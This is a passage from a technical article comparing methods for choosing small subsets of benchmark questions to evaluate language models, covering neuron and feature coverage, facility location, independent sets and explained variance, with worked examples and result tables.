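EffiEval has the highest tau on all four benchmarks, but only the GSM8K result is a large improvement over random selection. On GSM8K, EffiEval put about 3 of the 136 pairs formed by the 17 models in the wrong order, and random selection about 9. EffiEval's advantage was about two pairs on MMLU, one on HellaSwag and less than one on ARC. Tau for random selection had a standard deviation of 0.036 to 0.048 across draws, so its average over five draws is uncertain by about 0.02. EffiEval's advantage in tau is smaller than that on ARC and HellaSwag, and about 1.5 times as large on MMLU.

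Even the GSM8K result looks less impressive at other subset sizes:

| GSM8K questions | Tau, random | Tau, EffiEval | Error, random | Error, EffiEval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.874 | 0.959 | 2.88 | 4.07 |
| 140 | 0.895 | 0.937 | 2.37 | 4.38 |
| 237 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 1.75 | 3.62 |
| 446 | 0.946 | 0.963 | 1.03 | 1.99 |

Adding 40 questions to the first 100 made EffiEval's ranking worse, which suggests that 100 was a lucky size. Its advantage over random selection falls from 0.085 to 0.017 as the subset grows, and at 446 questions clustering does equally well (0.961). EffiEval's score error stays well above that of a random subset of the same size. This points to a bias in the difficulty of the selected questions, although such a bias can leave the ranking almost unchanged.

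The results at 140 questions come from a second way of choosing the size. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest run of 200 consecutive sizes at which tau stays above 0.9 without a trend, and took the size in the middle. On MMLU this reduces the subset from 2,082 questions to 669, with a tau of 0.971 compared with 0.951 for random selection. But the rule requires all the models' scores on the full benchmark, which a small subset is supposed to make unnecessary.

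The comparison with metabench casts more doubt on coverage as the reason for good rankings. At its own subset sizes, metabench reached 0.937 on ARC and 0.933 on MMLU, while EffiEval reached 0.878 and 0.885. Yet metabench's 96 MMLU questions cover only 10.6% of the neurons that the full benchmark activates, compared with 11.5% for 100 random questions. Instead of maximizing coverage, metabench selects the questions that best distinguish models of different ability. EffiEval has the advantage of not needing past results from many models. It needs one 8-billion-parameter model to answer the pool once, whereas the methods based on past results used between 400 and 5,000 models per benchmark.

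Wang and colleagues also report that EffiEval separates models more reliably. They ran each selection method 50 times and counted the pairs of models whose score ranges didn't overlap. On MMLU, EffiEval separated 82.4% of the pairs, compared with 44.9% for random selection. A method scores well on this measure mostly by selecting the same questions every time. A fixed list of 100 arbitrary questions would separate every pair of models that didn't tie on it, even if it ranked them badly. On HellaSwag, where EffiEval's selections differed most from run to run, it separated fewer pairs than clustering did (73.5% against 77.9%).

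### An undefined random step

It isn't entirely clear which algorithm produced these numbers. Wang and colleagues attribute the $1 - 1/e$ bound to "the greedy approach with random sampling" but don't explain what they sample. The algorithm they print is plain greedy selection, with no random step except perhaps tie-breaking. Still, the selections differ between runs. Of the questions selected in at least one of five runs, 79.6% were selected in all five on ARC, 60.5% on GSM8K, 44.5% on MMLU and only 5.9% on HellaSwag.

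Random tie-breaking could explain this. Because every question covers at most 448 neurons, many questions may cover exactly the same number, in which case the first pick is random and affects all the later ones. The 1978 theorem would still apply in full, since it allows any choice among tied items. Alternatively, each step may consider only a random sample of the pool, a known way to save time. That variant has a slightly weaker guarantee, which holds only on average.

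### When the indicator model is a poor choice

The choice of indicator model matters a lot. Wang and colleagues repeated the 80% experiment with two other models, keeping the number of questions the same. This table shows Kendall's tau:

| Indicator model | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.867 | 0.985 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.888 |
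| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.952 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.912 |
| None (random selection) | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.911 | 0.968 |

In three of the twelve cases, the selected questions ranked the models worse than random questions did. One was Llama on HellaSwag, where Llama refused to answer some questions for safety reasons. The neuron sets for those questions presumably contain the neurons behind a refusal instead of those behind an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore used Qwen2.5-7B for all their main HellaSwag results. The other two were the Qwen models on MMLU, where the score errors were 10.85 and 9.41 points, compared with 0.94 for random selection. Wang and colleagues explain that some of the selected questions were so easy that they didn't distinguish between models.

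These errors are hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that the selection is independent of performance. To support it, they compared the number of neurons that Llama activated on questions it answered correctly and incorrectly, and found no significant difference. But that test concerns how many neurons a group of questions activates. Greedy selection can still favor easy questions if these activate unusual neurons, and with a Qwen indicator on MMLU it evidently did. An evaluator who has only one indicator model and no full results to compare with can't tell a good selection from a bad one. (How selections transfer between models is a larger question than this one experiment.)

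Wang and colleagues report no test of the cutoff. Cao and colleagues tried several definitions of an activated neuron, which changed the size of the universe. MMLU activates 18.0% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under the contribution score above, 9.1% under the ten highest raw activations per layer, and 6.5% under a gradient-based score. The models' order by this index remained similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. But greedy selection depends on which neurons each question activates, and neither group tested whether different definitions lead to the same selected questions.

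### Does an activated neuron mean an exercised capability?

Some evidence supports the assumption. Wang and colleagues give one example per benchmark of questions with similar and dissimilar sets of neurons. In GSM8K, a question about John's and Jim's ages shares the most neurons, relative to the size of the two sets, with another question about ages, and the fewest with one about the price of floor tiles. In MMLU, a question on market failure is closest to another microeconomics question and furthest from one about accounting.

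Cao and colleagues identified the neurons that Llama-3-8B-Instruct relied on for GSM8K or ARC, disabled more and more of them, and measured accuracy on both benchmarks. Accuracy fell much faster than when they disabled the same number of random neurons. Disabling the GSM8K neurons reduced accuracy sharply on GSM8K but less on ARC. Disabling the ARC neurons hurt both about equally, which Cao and colleagues attribute to ARC also requiring mathematical reasoning.

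This experiment shows that the selected neurons help produce the answers and that they differ between kinds of task. But it tested each benchmark's neurons as a group, so it doesn't show that each neuron represents a separate capability, or that a neuron activated by only one question in a thousand represents anything. This matters because EffiEval counts every neuron equally, and its later picks depend on the rarely activated ones.

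Comparisons between related models also suggest that the number of activated neurons doesn't directly measure how many capabilities a benchmark tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized for programming, activates 34.4% of its neurons on MMLU, while the general version of the same size activates 17.7%. The programming model also answers fewer questions correctly (65.6% against 71.3%). The same questions are unlikely to test about twice as many capabilities in the programming model. Cao and colleagues interpret such differences as wasted effort, which makes sense for their purposes but fits poorly with the idea that each additional neuron is an additional capability tested.

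Software engineers use a similar idea, and have argued about it for years. They measure what share of a program's code their tests run, because a test can't find a bug in code that never runs. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks with DeepXplore, a testing system that measured the share of neurons a set of inputs activates. Many variants followed, but the approach also drew criticism. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing.

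Most of that work concerned image recognition. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two versions of each, one with a small edit that left the model's answer unchanged (such as "How" to "Htow") and one with a small edit that made the model fail (such as "medicine" to "medicwne"). If coverage detects errors, the texts that made the model fail should raise it more. On average across 33 combinations of measure and model type, they raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more. Almost all the added coverage came from the texts being new, whether or not the model failed on them.

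Ren and colleagues had better results for variety. Coverage rose with the spread of the texts in 26 of the 33 combinations, and with a more even balance of categories in 30. An evaluator therefore has some reason to trust neuron coverage for choosing varied questions, but very little reason to expect high coverage to expose failures. The error test was a hard one, though, because the two altered texts differ only by a misspelling or a changed word, whereas benchmark questions differ in subject and in the skills they need.

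Their experiment also shows how much the cutoff can affect coverage. At the lowest of three cutoffs, the original 5,000 texts already activated all of BERT's neurons and 97% of Llama-2's, so there was almost nothing left to cover. At the highest cutoff, the same texts activated 83% and 37%.

### Internal features as an alternative to neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a questionable unit of capability. A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to find better units. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and some have a recognizable meaning, such as dogs or the Golden Gate Bridge. If $x$ is the internal state and $z$ lists the strength of every feature, a common form of training minimizes

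$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the state rebuilt from the features. The first term penalizes an inaccurate reconstruction and the second, with $\lambda$ setting its weight, penalizes the use of many features at once. For coverage selection, features simply replace neurons as the elements, and the greedy bound stays the same.

The best evidence that feature coverage is useful comes from training data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used a language model to identify the features relevant to a task, then measured what share of these a training set activated, relative to a large reference collection. This share correlated strongly ($r = 0.95$) with how well models performed after training on the set. When they generated 2,000 examples to activate the missing features, these worked about as well on an instruction-following test as 300,000 from an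 earlier method. Restricting the universe to relevant features is equivalent to giving the others zero weight, so the objective remains monotone and submodular. However, Li and colleagues did not select benchmark questions, and good training data doesn't necessarily make good test questions.

Their rule for deciding whether a feature is activated also has the length bias that EffiEval avoids. The rule compares the feature's highest activation over all the tokens of a text with a fixed cutoff. The models they study process text from left to right, so adding text to the end can't lower that maximum, and longer texts tend to activate more features. Anyone who uses this rule to select questions should limit text length or correct for it.

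How quickly coverage fills up depends on the rule for counting a feature as covered. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) counted a feature as covered if it was active at all. Their reference set of 200 short Wikipedia passages covered 97% of a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2 2B. For GPT-2, it covered 72% of a dictionary of 32,000 features but only 39% of one with 128,000. Some dictionaries for the first layer were more than 99% covered after roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts. Those for deeper layers filled up more slowly, partly because some of their features almost never activate.

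Cao and colleagues used a much stricter rule, under which each question activates at most 50 features per layer. Under this rule, the 14,042 questions of MMLU activate only 13.0% of the features in Llama-3.1-8B. That is more than half a million features, because each of the 32 layers has a dictionary of about 128,000 features. With a limit of 10 features per layer, the share is 5.6%.

With the loose rule, greedy selection may add almost no coverage after a few hundred questions, but even a good selection covers little of the dictionary under the strict rule. A statement such as "this subset covers 90% of the model's features" therefore can't be interpreted without the size of the dictionary and the rule for counting a feature as active.

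Features, like neurons, can respond to unrelated things. Joshi and colleagues show one GPT-2 feature that activates on fish-spawning areas, alimony payments and alarm clocks. Training another autoencoder on the same model can also produce a different dictionary of features, so a selection might depend on which of two equally good dictionaries the evaluator used. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the point about reproducibility in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Every layer also needs its own autoencoder, and autoencoders are expensive to train and publicly available for only a few models. Wang and colleagues used neurons so that the method would work more widely.

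### Why the advantage over random selection lies in rare elements

Random selection is hard to beat because it covers common elements almost automatically. If an element occurs in a share $p$ of a large pool, $k$ random questions cover it with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. For 100 questions, this gives:

| Share of questions containing the element | Chance that 100 random questions cover it |
|---:|---:|
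| 5% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 63.4% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |

Greedy selection can barely improve the coverage of elements that occur in 5% of the questions. All of its potential advantage comes from the rare elements near the bottom of the table, so the size of that advantage depends on how many rare elements there are.

At least 82% of the neurons in MMLU's universe occur in fewer than 1% of its questions. A neuron that occurs in at least 1% of the questions has at least a 63% chance of being covered by 100 random ones. If more than 18% of the neurons were that common, random subsets of that size would cover more than the 11.5% that Wang and colleagues measured. On GSM8K, where 100 random questions cover 30.1%, the same reasoning shows that at least half the neurons occur in fewer than 1% of the questions.

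HellaSwag leaves much less room for improvement, because 100 random questions already cover 60.8% of the neurons. Greedy selection needs 125 questions to reach 80%. Since each pick adds no more new neurons than the one before, the first 100 must cover between 64% and 80%. MMLU leaves more room, but each question covers at most 448 neurons, so no selection of 100 questions can cover more than about 54% of the 83,000 neurons. How close greedy selection can get to that limit depends on how the rare neurons are distributed. A few picks can add a lot of coverage if some questions cover many rare neurons, but even the best selection gains slowly if each question covers only one or two.

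Covering rare neurons is worthwhile only if they correspond to rare capabilities, and EffiEval's cutoff makes this doubtful. It keeps 14 neurons per layer for every question, even one that exercises nothing unusual. The last few may have barely outscored the next candidates and might not appear if the question were reworded. Greedy selection would favor questions that add these accidental neurons because it can't distinguish them from neurons that reflect rare capabilities. For the same reason, a garbled question, or one that the indicator model refuses to answer, could rank near the top of the list.

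An evaluator could check this by rephrasing every question, running the indicator again and seeing which rare neurons reappear. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test. An evaluator could also give a weight of zero to neurons that only one or two questions activate, and the guarantee would still hold for the weighted objective. This would remove much of the noise, but also any real behavior that only one or two questions test, and finding such behavior is the main reason to prefer coverage over a random draw.

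## Covering questions by their similarity to one another

To measure neuron coverage, an evaluator has to run a model on the whole pool and record its neuron activations. Letting the questions cover one another takes less compute. Each question is then both a candidate for selection and an element to cover, and a selected question covers the others to the extent that it resembles them. The evaluator can compute these similarities from the text alone, without first having a model answer the questions.

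The usual objective is *facility location*, which credits every question with its similarity to the most similar selected question:

$$f(S) = \sum_{j \in V} \max_{i \in S} s_{ij}, \qquad f(\emptyset) = 0$$

Here $s_{ij}$ measures how well question $i$ represents question $j$. The name "facility location" comes from choosing sites for shops or warehouses. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes the items as possible sites and the elements as clients, each of which uses the open facility that benefits it most. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests calling the objective the "k-means of submodular functions", because it resembles clustering and needs only a table of similarities.

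### An example with four questions

Suppose the pool has four questions with these similarities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each question's gain as the first pick is the sum of its row, which is 2.2 for A, 2.6 for B, 2.3 for C and 1.7 for D. Greedy selection picks B, which then represents A with similarity 0.8, C with 0.6 and D with only 0.2. Adding A would gain 0.2, adding C would gain 0.6 (0.4 for C itself and 0.2 for D), and adding D would gain 0.8 (all for D itself). The second pick is therefore D, even though it has the lowest row sum. B and D have a combined coverage of 3.4, the highest of any pair. B and C, the two questions with the highest row sums, reach 3.2.

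If every similarity is 0 or 1, facility location is exactly maximum coverage. Rounding the table at 0.5 makes A cover {A, B}, B cover {A, B, C}, C cover {B, C} and D cover {D}. Each question then contributes 1 if some selected question covers it and 0 otherwise, so $f(S)$ counts the covered questions.

Intermediate similarities also fit into the coverage framework if we cut every question into layers. Question A has similarities 0.1 to D, 0.3 to C, 0.8 to B and 1 to itself. Replace it with four elements of weight 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Let D cover the first of them, C the first two, B the first three and A all four. For any selection, the covered weight is then the highest similarity to A. After the same step for every question, facility location is a weighted coverage function, and everything proved for those applies to it. (Bilmes uses a similar sorting trick to rewrite facility location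 as a different standard type of submodular function.)

### The direct proof, and why similarities must not be negative

*Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Nian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct proof without the layers. Let $S \subseteq T$, and let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the highest similarity between question $j$ and any question in $S$ and $T$, respectively, or 0 if the set is empty.

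1. A larger selection can only offer a closer representative, so $a_j \leq b_j$ for every $j$. Hence $f(S) \leq f(T)$, and $f$ is monotone.
2. Adding item $i$ raises the contribution of question $j$ by $\max(s_{ij} - a_j, 0)$ on top of $S$ and by $\max(s_{ij} - b_j, 0)$ on top of $T$.
3. Because $a_j \leq b_j$, the increase on top of $S$ is at least as large. Summing over all $j$ shows that $f$ is submodular.

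Since $f(\emptyset) = 0$ as well, greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum. The proof also works if the similarities are asymmetric or the questions have different weights, as long as no weight is negative.

With negative similarities, the first pick can lower the objective, which breaks monotonicity. A question with similarity −0.5 to everything selected contributes less than it did when nothing was selected. For this reason, *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) defines the function only for non-negative entries. This restriction matters in practice because cosine similarity, the most common measure for text, ranges from −1 to 1.

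Negative values can be replaced with zero, or the cosine can be rescaled to $(1 + \cos)/2$, as Nian and colleagues do. Both make the theorem applicable, but rescaling makes its guarantee less informative. Two unrelated texts with a cosine of 0 now have a similarity of 0.5. If no cosine in the pool is negative, any single question reaches at least half of the highest possible value, so a guarantee of 63% of the optimum rules out very little. The greedy algorithm still picks the same questions, and only the ratio to the optimum rises, as it did when 90 points were added to the coverage function earlier.

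### Selecting from 35 benchmarks by text alone

Yao and colleagues applied facility location to their pool of 61,498 questions from 35 benchmarks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Combine each question with its correct answer or grading material, where the benchmark has any. For SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, this is the reference fix.
2. Convert the combined text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a model (here Qwen3-Embedding-4B) trained to give texts with related meanings similar lists.
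3. Take the cosine between each pair of embeddings, with negative values set to zero. Set the similarity to zero for questions from different benchmarks, and keep only the strongest of the remaining similarities.
4. Run greedy selection on the facility location objective.

Without the cut in step 3, the objective almost immediately stops distinguishing between candidates. If 1,000 questions all have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, the first pick adds 600.4 to the objective. Every later pick adds 0.4, because the only question it represents better than before is itself. Real similarities vary more, but Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern. With a nearly full table, the gains collapsed within the first few dozen picks, and greedy selection then chose questions based on tiny differences.

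With most similarities set to zero, a selected question gets credit only for the questions most similar to it, so representing a second region of the pool still adds value after the first is covered. If so many are removed that each question resembles only itself, every candidate adds 1 and the selection order is arbitrary. The thinned table is still non-negative, so the $1 - 1/e$ bound holds for it, but the bound does not guarantee the selection's value on the full table.

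The test used 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged the errors over a three-way split of the models. Overall error is the relative error of a model's estimated overall score, so 0.05 means the estimate is off by 3 points when the true score is 60. Capability error is the same measure applied to the separate scores in tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics.

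| Method | Overall, 80 questions | Overall, 200 questions | Capability, 80 questions | Capability, 200 questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.213 | 0.174 |
| Facility location | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| k-means clustering | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.254 | 0.141 |
| Determinant (covariance) | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.266 | 0.159 |
| Determinant (mutual information) | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.244 | 0.202 |

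The determinant methods score a selection by the determinant of its similarity matrix, which is large when the selected questions differ from each other. The mutual-information version also accounts for the unselected questions. At 200 questions, it has a lower overall error than facility location, but the difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the numbers, and its capability error is higher than random selection's. No other method tested has a lower overall error than facility location at either size.

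Facility location beats random selection by a third or more in every column. But its error on the overall score is no lower with 200 questions than with 80, even though each of the 120 additional picks raised the objective. Its estimates of the capability scores did improve.

Yao and colleagues also tried similarities learned from past results, where two questions are close if models tend to succeed and fail on them together. Unlike text similarities, these change with the models available. With 80 questions, the overall error rose from 0.050 to 0.141, probably because 18 models are too few to learn such similarities from. When they relearned the similarities from different groups of models, the rank correlation between the resulting sets was as low as 0.30 on one benchmark and never above 0.92.

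### How much of the gain comes from stratification

This design sets the similarity between questions from different benchmarks to zero, so selecting an MMLU question does not help cover similar questions in MMLU-Pro. Each benchmark therefore needs selected questions of its own. This suits Yao and colleagues' overall score, in which the 30 questions of AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) count as much as the 14,042 of MMLU.

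A plain random draw is badly suited to that score. MMLU and MMLU-Pro make up 42% of the pool. Going by the sizes of the 35 benchmarks, a uniform draw of 80 questions would include questions from only about 18 benchmarks on average, and a draw of 200 would include questions from about 25. A much simpler remedy would be to draw two or three random questions from every benchmark. Yao and colleagues list only one random baseline, and they don't describe any of their baselines as stratified. If that random baseline is a uniform draw, some, and possibly most, of the improvement in the table comes from spreading the questions over the benchmarks, which doesn't require embeddings.

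Facility location without the zeros also clearly beat random selection at every budget from 70 to 200, so the method doesn't depend on forced stratification. Stratification may still explain the advantage, though. Coding tasks, tool-use dialogues and trivia questions look very different as text, so facility location may spread its picks over the benchmarks even when nothing forces it to.

The zeros don't guarantee every benchmark a place, either. A question from AIME 2025 can gain at most 30, because it can represent only that benchmark's 30 questions. A question from MMLU can gain far more, unless the thinning limits how many questions count as similar to it. The sparsity setting therefore affects both the balance between benchmarks and the choice of questions within them. Yao and colleagues tuned this setting on model scores, although the rest of the selection uses no model results. An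 evaluator with new benchmarks and no past results would have to reuse their setting or guess.

The same tools can order whole benchmarks. Yao and colleagues measured the overlap of two benchmarks $A$ and $B$ as

$$\frac{f(A) + f(B) - f(A \cup B)}{\min(f(A), f(B))}$$

where $f$ is facility location with the similarities between benchmarks left in. They then ran greedy selection with these overlaps as the similarities. (Correlations between past benchmark scores can take the place of text here too.) MMLU came first. AIME 2025 came 8th and AIME 2024 34th, which makes sense for two editions of one contest. MMLU-Pro, the second-largest benchmark in the pool, came only 25th because MMLU already covered it. But MMLU-Pro exists because people wanted a harder MMLU. Its questions resemble the older ones as text, and an evaluator who skipped it on those grounds would lose the very thing it was built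 to add.

### Selecting whole subjects by how well they help one another

Similarity can also come from what a model does with the questions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BENTO*, select whole tasks, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, and measure whether examples from one task help a model with another:

1. For each pair of tasks, put a few solved examples from task $i$ in front of questions from task $j$, and record how many of the questions Llama-2-13B answers correctly.
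2. Subtract the average result for task $j$, so that a hard task doesn't look unrelated to everything.
3. Each task now has a row of numbers that describes how much it helps with every other task. Define the similarity of two tasks as a constant $c$ minus the distance between their rows.
4. Select tasks greedily with facility location, and use a model's performance on them as the estimate for the full benchmark.

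The constant $c$ keeps the similarities positive. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1.5 times the largest distance, so every similarity lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times that distance. Selecting any single task therefore achieves at least a third of the highest conceivable value. A larger $c$ would leave the selection unchanged and make the guarantee even less informative.

A second variant first smooths the similarities with a technique called Laplacian eigenmaps, which preserves close relationships and discards distant ones. It then takes cosines, so the bound applies only if none of them is negative. The results on MMLU for 14 models were as follows, with the error again relative to the true scores:

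| Tasks selected | Random | Direct variant | Smoothed variant |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.123 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.110 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.113 |

With three of the 57 tasks, the smoothed variant had an error of 0.029, about a fifth of the error from random selection, while the direct variant did worse than random. With eight tasks, the direct variant did well and the smoothed one did much worse than random. Zhao and colleagues observe that the smoothed variant tends to do better for small selections and the direct one for larger ones. This is a useful rule of thumb, but an evaluator needs the full scores to find where the switch happens on a new benchmark.

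The error varies even more on FLAN, a collection of 66 language tasks. The smoothed variant had an error of 0.07 with four tasks and 1.44 with five, compared with 0.77 for five random tasks. FLAN scores are perplexities, which have no upper limit, so a single task can badly distort an average. Adding a task never lowers the facility location objective, so its value can't be used to detect these increases in error.

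A single unusual task can also raise the error sharply on MMLU. As another baseline, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick representative subjects based on their names. The first six subjects it picked gave an error of 0.034, and adding the seventh, professional law, raised the error to 0.160.

The similarity measure seems to matter more than the selection algorithm. K-medoids clustering, which also picks real tasks as representatives, did about as well as facility location when both used the same task similarities. When similarity was based on shared words instead of transfer between tasks, facility location with three tasks did worse than random selection, with an error of about 0.18 or 0.22 depending on the variant.

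### Choosing questions for tuning a prompt

Nian and colleagues use facility location to choose questions for automatic prompt optimization, in which one language model proposes instructions for another, such as a way to approach a math problem. A program scores each proposal on a small set of questions, and the best scores guide the next proposals. The set has to distinguish better instructions from worse ones, but it doesn't need to reproduce any benchmark score.

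They compared plain facility location with a version that gives more weight to questions on which the model being scored was less confident, and with taking the lowest-confidence questions regardless of similarity. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting instructions, averaged over GSM8K, MATH and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). The small sets had 75 questions for each mathematics benchmark and 20 for GPQA-Diamond, and the large sets had 262 and 40.

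| Evaluation questions | Small sets | Large sets | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No optimization | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Random | 65.7 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Facility location | 65.8 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Facility location, weighted by difficulty | 67.8 | 66.4 | 67.1 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 67.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

Plain facility location did worse on average than choosing questions at random. On MATH, the larger set led to instructions that scored 70.3%, compared with 73.2% for the starting instruction. Ranking by stated confidence had the best average, although it doesn't try to avoid duplicates. Each average covers only two runs per setting, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The comparison doesn't support choosing representative questions for this task.

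Yao and colleagues found the reverse. Selecting the hardest questions did far worse than every other method, with an overall error of 0.693 at a budget of 80. The two results are compatible because hard questions give a poor estimate of an average score, but they can still help choose between two instructions that both produce correct answers to typical questions.

### Forbidding near-duplicates instead of rewarding coverage

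Facility location discourages duplicates only indirectly, because a second copy adds nothing to the objective. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues forbid them outright in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026). They link every pair of questions whose embeddings are closer than some threshold, then look for the largest set of questions with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set.

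In the four-question example, a threshold of 0.5 links A to B and B to C. The largest set with no linked pair is A, C and D, which leaves out B, the most representative question in the pool. With a budget of three, greedy facility location picks B, D and C, which includes the linked pair B and C. Both selections happen to score 3.8 on the facility location objective.

Every question outside the independent set is linked to one inside it, since otherwise adding it would make the set larger. The set therefore covers the whole pool in the all-or-nothing sense, but it uses as many questions as the rule allows, whereas set cover would use as few as possible. If one central question resembles ten others that don't resemble each other, facility location can represent all eleven with the central one, while the independent set takes the other ten. The threshold determines the size of the set, so the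 evaluator doesn't choose a budget.

There is also no counterpart to the 63% guarantee. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find an independent set that is at least some fixed fraction of the largest one's size. This matters little at this scale, since an exact solver took about 30 to 120 seconds for 1,000 questions.

Kjorvezir and colleagues tested 2,558 combinations of embedding, distance measure, threshold and solver on the results of 66 models. Their recommended setting links the closest 20% of all question pairs, which is a loose definition of redundancy. The next table compares the subsets it selects with random subsets of the same size. Spearman's rho measures agreement with the full ranking, where 1 means identical, and errors are in percentage points.

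| Benchmark | Questions kept | Rho, independent set | Rho, random | Error, independent set | Error, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Random subsets rank the models as well as the independent set or slightly better, and their score errors are much smaller. Sampling in proportion to the subject categories gave the same rho as plain random sampling on the three benchmarks that have categories. The independent set is more balanced because it takes a smaller share of its questions from crowded subjects. On MMLU-Pro, the share of mathematics falls from 12.5% to 6.4%, and biology rises from 5.9% to 11.7%. Its selections were more evenly spread over subjects than at least 92% of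 random ones, although the method did not use subject labels. An evaluator who wants breadth may prefer this balance, but it also changes the difficulty of the test, which explains the larger score errors.

Kjorvezir and colleagues then tested whether questions with similar text are interchangeable. They paired each discarded question with its nearest retained neighbor in the embedding and counted how often a model got both right or both wrong. On GPQA this happened 58.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for pairs that matched only in category and difficulty. The figures were 64.2% and 64.0% on MMLU-Pro, and 62.5% for both kinds of pair on Omni-MATH. Similarity in the embedding therefore added almost no predictive value beyond category and difficulty.

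This is also a problem for facility location, which relies on the same kind of similarity. The most similar method in their comparison is k-medoids, which minimizes the distance from each question to its closest representative. At the recommended threshold, k-medoids reached an average rho of 0.987, against 0.986 for random subsets. Those tests selected questions within one benchmark at a time, so there was no imbalance between benchmarks to correct. Yao and colleagues report large gains across 35 benchmarks, and the contrast is another reason to suspect that stratification accounts for much of those gains.

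## Selection objectives that the bound does not cover

Similar wording turned out to be a poor sign that models get the same questions right. Past results show this kind of overlap directly, and here they are used to select whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. A *score matrix* has one row per model already tested and one column per benchmark. If two columns are strongly correlated, a new model may need to be tested on only one of the two benchmarks.

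Greedy selection can be used with any objective computed from such a matrix, but the $1 - 1/e$ bound holds only if the objective is zero on the empty set, monotone and submodular. Facility location on correlations meets these conditions if negative correlations are counted as zero, but three other natural objectives do not.

### Explained variance, where a gain can grow

An evaluator who skips some benchmarks usually wants to predict the missing scores from the others. Let $R$ be the correlation matrix of the $N$ benchmarks, and let $R^2(j \mid A)$ be the share of the variation in benchmark $j$ that a linear regression on the selected set $A$ accounts for. *Explained variance* adds up these shares over all benchmarks:

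$$F_{EV}(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} R^2(j \mid A) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{jA}\, R_{AA}^{-1}\, R_{Aj}$$

Here $R_{AA}$ contains the correlations among the selected benchmarks, and $R_{jA}$ contains those between $j$ and the selected benchmarks. Each selected benchmark explains all of its own variance, so it contributes 1 to $F_{EV}$. If the correlations are exact, the regression explains a fraction $(F_{EV} - k)/(N - k)$ of the variance of the $N - k$ skipped benchmarks, so maximizing this objective is the same as maximizing prediction accuracy.

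Explained variance is zero on the empty set and monotone, because a regression with one more predictor never explains less. It isn't submodular. Smola shows this with five benchmarks built from two independent skills, $u$ and $v$. Call them reading and arithmetic:

$$z_1 = u, \qquad z_2 = \rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, v, \qquad z_i = \beta v + \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\, \varepsilon_i \quad (i = 3, 4, 5)$$

Benchmark 1 measures reading, benchmark 2 measures a mixture of reading and arithmetic, and the other three measure arithmetic, each with its own noise $\varepsilon_i$. We set $\rho^2 = \beta^2 = 0.9$, so benchmark 2 measures mostly reading.

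On its own, benchmark 1 explains itself and 90% of benchmark 2, a gain of 1.90. If benchmark 2 is already in the selection, the gain of benchmark 1 is larger:

| Benchmark | Explained by 2 alone | Explained by 1 and 2 | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3, 4 and 5, each | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Total | 2.17 | 4.70 | 2.53 |

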